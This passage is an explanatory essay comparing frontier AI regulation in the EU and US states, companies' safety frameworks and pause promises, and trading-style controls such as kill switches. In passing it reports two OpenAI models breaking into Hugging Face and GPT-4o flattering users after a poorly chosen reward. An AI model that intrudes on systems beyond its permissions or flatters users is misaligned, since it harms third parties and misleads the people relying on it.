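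Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It may release the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it cannot find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The second exception resembles Anthropic's argument for releasing Sonnet 5.5, and both are unreliable if testers missed a danger in the earlier model.

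Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also examine models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

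The Commission also has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Chinese business news service Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as more demanding than that title suggests.

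*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, what they had changed as a result, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

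### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and whether outsiders took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Because the law concentrates on disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, OpenAI would not have had to report the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

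New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026.

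A fine has to be large enough to make obeying a rule cheaper than breaking it. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, and obeying a rule would delay a release by a week and cost $50 million in sales. An EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million. If regulators catch one violation in ten, that averages $60 million per violation, so obeying is cheaper. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which averages $100,000. A developer that cared only about money would ignore California's rule, unless it feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

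The US government has left testing before release voluntary. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that sets up a framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, so that trusted partners can strengthen their cyber defences. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, already examined models before release under voluntary agreements.

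Under the final June order, the government asks for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If defenders can repair 20 flaws a day, as in the earlier example of Mythos Preview, they would repair 600 of 3,000 in a month and 1,800 in 90 days. The administration also sought to counter state AI laws with an order in December 2025, and in a March 2026 framework it recommended that Congress adopt a single federal approach, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026).

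### What companies promise, and when they may change it

Both the EU's Code and California's law rely on frameworks that companies write themselves and can revise. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with adequate safeguards. OpenAI added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

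OpenAI attached conditions to this adjustment. It promised to first confirm that the rival's release had really changed the risks, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is more careful than saying that someone else will do it. It resembles Glover's threshold case, in which one more contribution does nothing because the harm is already done.

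But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions held, probably while losing customers to the rival. If every company keeps its safeguards only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, the least careful company in effect sets the standard for all of them. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

OpenAI also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people on a large scale. It said it would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of use and watch for violations after release. One outside safety researcher, who spoke anonymously, thought this reasonable because persuasion is hard to test beforehand. It is, but monitoring has gaps too. It may detect an account that posts 10,000 political messages, but it is unlikely to detect a chatbot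 that makes each of a million undecided voters slightly more likely to choose one party.

The change had less effect in Europe than it first seemed. Some members of the European Parliament worried that a draft of the Code had also made such tests voluntary, but the final version, which OpenAI signed, includes harmful manipulation among the four dangers that signatories must assess. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025.

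In February 2026, Anthropic revised a more basic promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Under the new version, it no longer promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. The company argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and plans for reducing them.

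This is the competition reason again, and Anthropic did not follow it consistently. Nine months later it delayed training its next model although its rivals had not stopped. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also weakens the case for dropping the promise, because it shows that a company can sometimes wait while its rivals continue. A promise to pause also lets outsiders hold a company to account if it doesn't pause, whereas a voluntary delay leaves the decision to the same executives every time.

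### Proposals for shared limits

If each company fears falling behind, a rule that binds them all removes much of the problem. In June 2026, Amodei called for such a rule in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had previously supported laws that only required disclosure, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have missed the most important dangers. Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks persuaded him that the dangers had become clear enough.

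He proposed that independent experts test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would examine four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. The proposal included protections against political favouritism. Either a public agency or private testers under government inspection could run the tests.

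Such a rule would address the concern of Chaudhry and Marcus, who wanted someone other than the maker to judge the evidence. It would not improve the evidence, because an outside tester can learn no more from a run without failures than the company could. It also would not cover flattery or antisemitism. Rivals might suspect a large company of wanting rules that small ones cannot afford, although the computing threshold would exempt most start-ups.

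The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 is equivalent to choosing each next word from eight equally likely options, and a lower score is better.

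Perplexity is attractive because companies already measure it and can forecast it well. But it is closely related to loss, and low loss does not show how a model will behave. Four days later, Kaplan replied in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. That would be unfortunate, since a poorly chosen reward in reinforcement learning helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

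Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

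### Trading and AI compared

| Control | Trading | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure cap | Firms must block orders above set limits, and EU firms must also cap each new program | No rule caps how many people a new model can reach, though the EU's Code suggests staged access |
| Stop control | Kill switch compulsory in the EU, automatic rejection of orders in the US | No general duty to build one, but the EU can restrict a model |
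| Rollback | No explicit duty, but EU firms must record every material change | No explicit duty, and impossible for published weights |
| Outside check | Regulators inspect, but firms do most of the yearly review | Outside evaluators under the EU's Code, with exceptions; voluntary federal testing in the US |
| Incident report | Prompt reports of security breaches in the EU | 2 to 15 days under the EU's Code, 15 days or 24 hours in California, 72 hours in New York from 2027 |
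| Who pays for harm | Mostly the firm, but other investors can lose too | Mostly users and outsiders, unless they sue; fines go to governments |

AI developers have more detailed duties to report incidents than trading firms do, but trading firms face much stricter limits on what a program can do before anyone notices an incident.

Trading regulators allow a firm to release an unpredictable program on the grounds that the possible damage is limited, provided the limits work automatically and the firm controls them. Under RTS 6, a firm may also learn how a program behaves by using it, if it starts with tight limits and monitors the program closely. It must start with tight limits again in a new market, even if results so far have been good. Regulators accept that programs will malfunction and cite this as a reason for limits, so a firm without them cannot defend itself by saying the failure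 was unavoidable.

The EU's Code also allows a developer to argue that damage will be limited, but the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. California and New York come close to accepting disclosure of risk as a justification, provided that a company publishes its framework and follows it. Disclosure helps researchers and journalists more than it helps people who receive scam emails. The White House order gives defenders time to adapt, if developers choose to take part. OpenAI's framework accepts competition as a justification under the conditions it lists, and Anthropic's accepts competition as a reason not to pause alone. No rule accepts deadlines or revenue as a reason, and none requires a company to show a net benefit, whereas a drug company has to show that its product works.

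### Where trading is a poor guide

AI companies could copy some trading rules almost directly. Suppose a company's shopping agents can each spend $50 a day without asking, and a million people use them. A bug that made every agent buy the same useless product could cost users $50 million in a day, though no single purchase would look strange. If the agents together spent $1 million in an hour, the company could halt them all until an employee turned them back on. Like a broker's limit on its total orders, this would contain the losses even if nobody had foreseen the bug. The limit would have to be well above normal spending, or ordinary purchases would trigger it.

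A dollar limit works for purchases because they have a price. A company can also limit what an agent deletes or sends, but it cannot put a dollar limit on a chatbot's explanations, because answers have no comparable measure of size. Length doesn't indicate danger either, since instructions for making a poison may be shorter than a harmless recipe.

Brokers also stand between a trading program and the exchange, so they can block its orders even if the program is out of control. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can intervene in a similar way, but nobody can once people have downloaded the weights.

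Trading firms and AI companies both choose many of their own limits. A trading firm that sets a limit too high usually loses its own money, and if other people lose money too, it can often repay them. If an AI company wrongly judges a risk acceptable, other people may be harmed, and compensation cannot reverse a death. Regulators therefore have more reason to check AI companies' limits than trading firms', but so far they have set fewer limits for AI companies.

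Even good limits at every firm might not prevent another Flash Crash, because many programs could still stop trading at once and leave too few buyers. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, and exchanges can pause trading for everyone while prices settle. AI companies have no equivalent of the exchange, so if several companies' agents began triggering one another's actions, each company could stop only its own agents.
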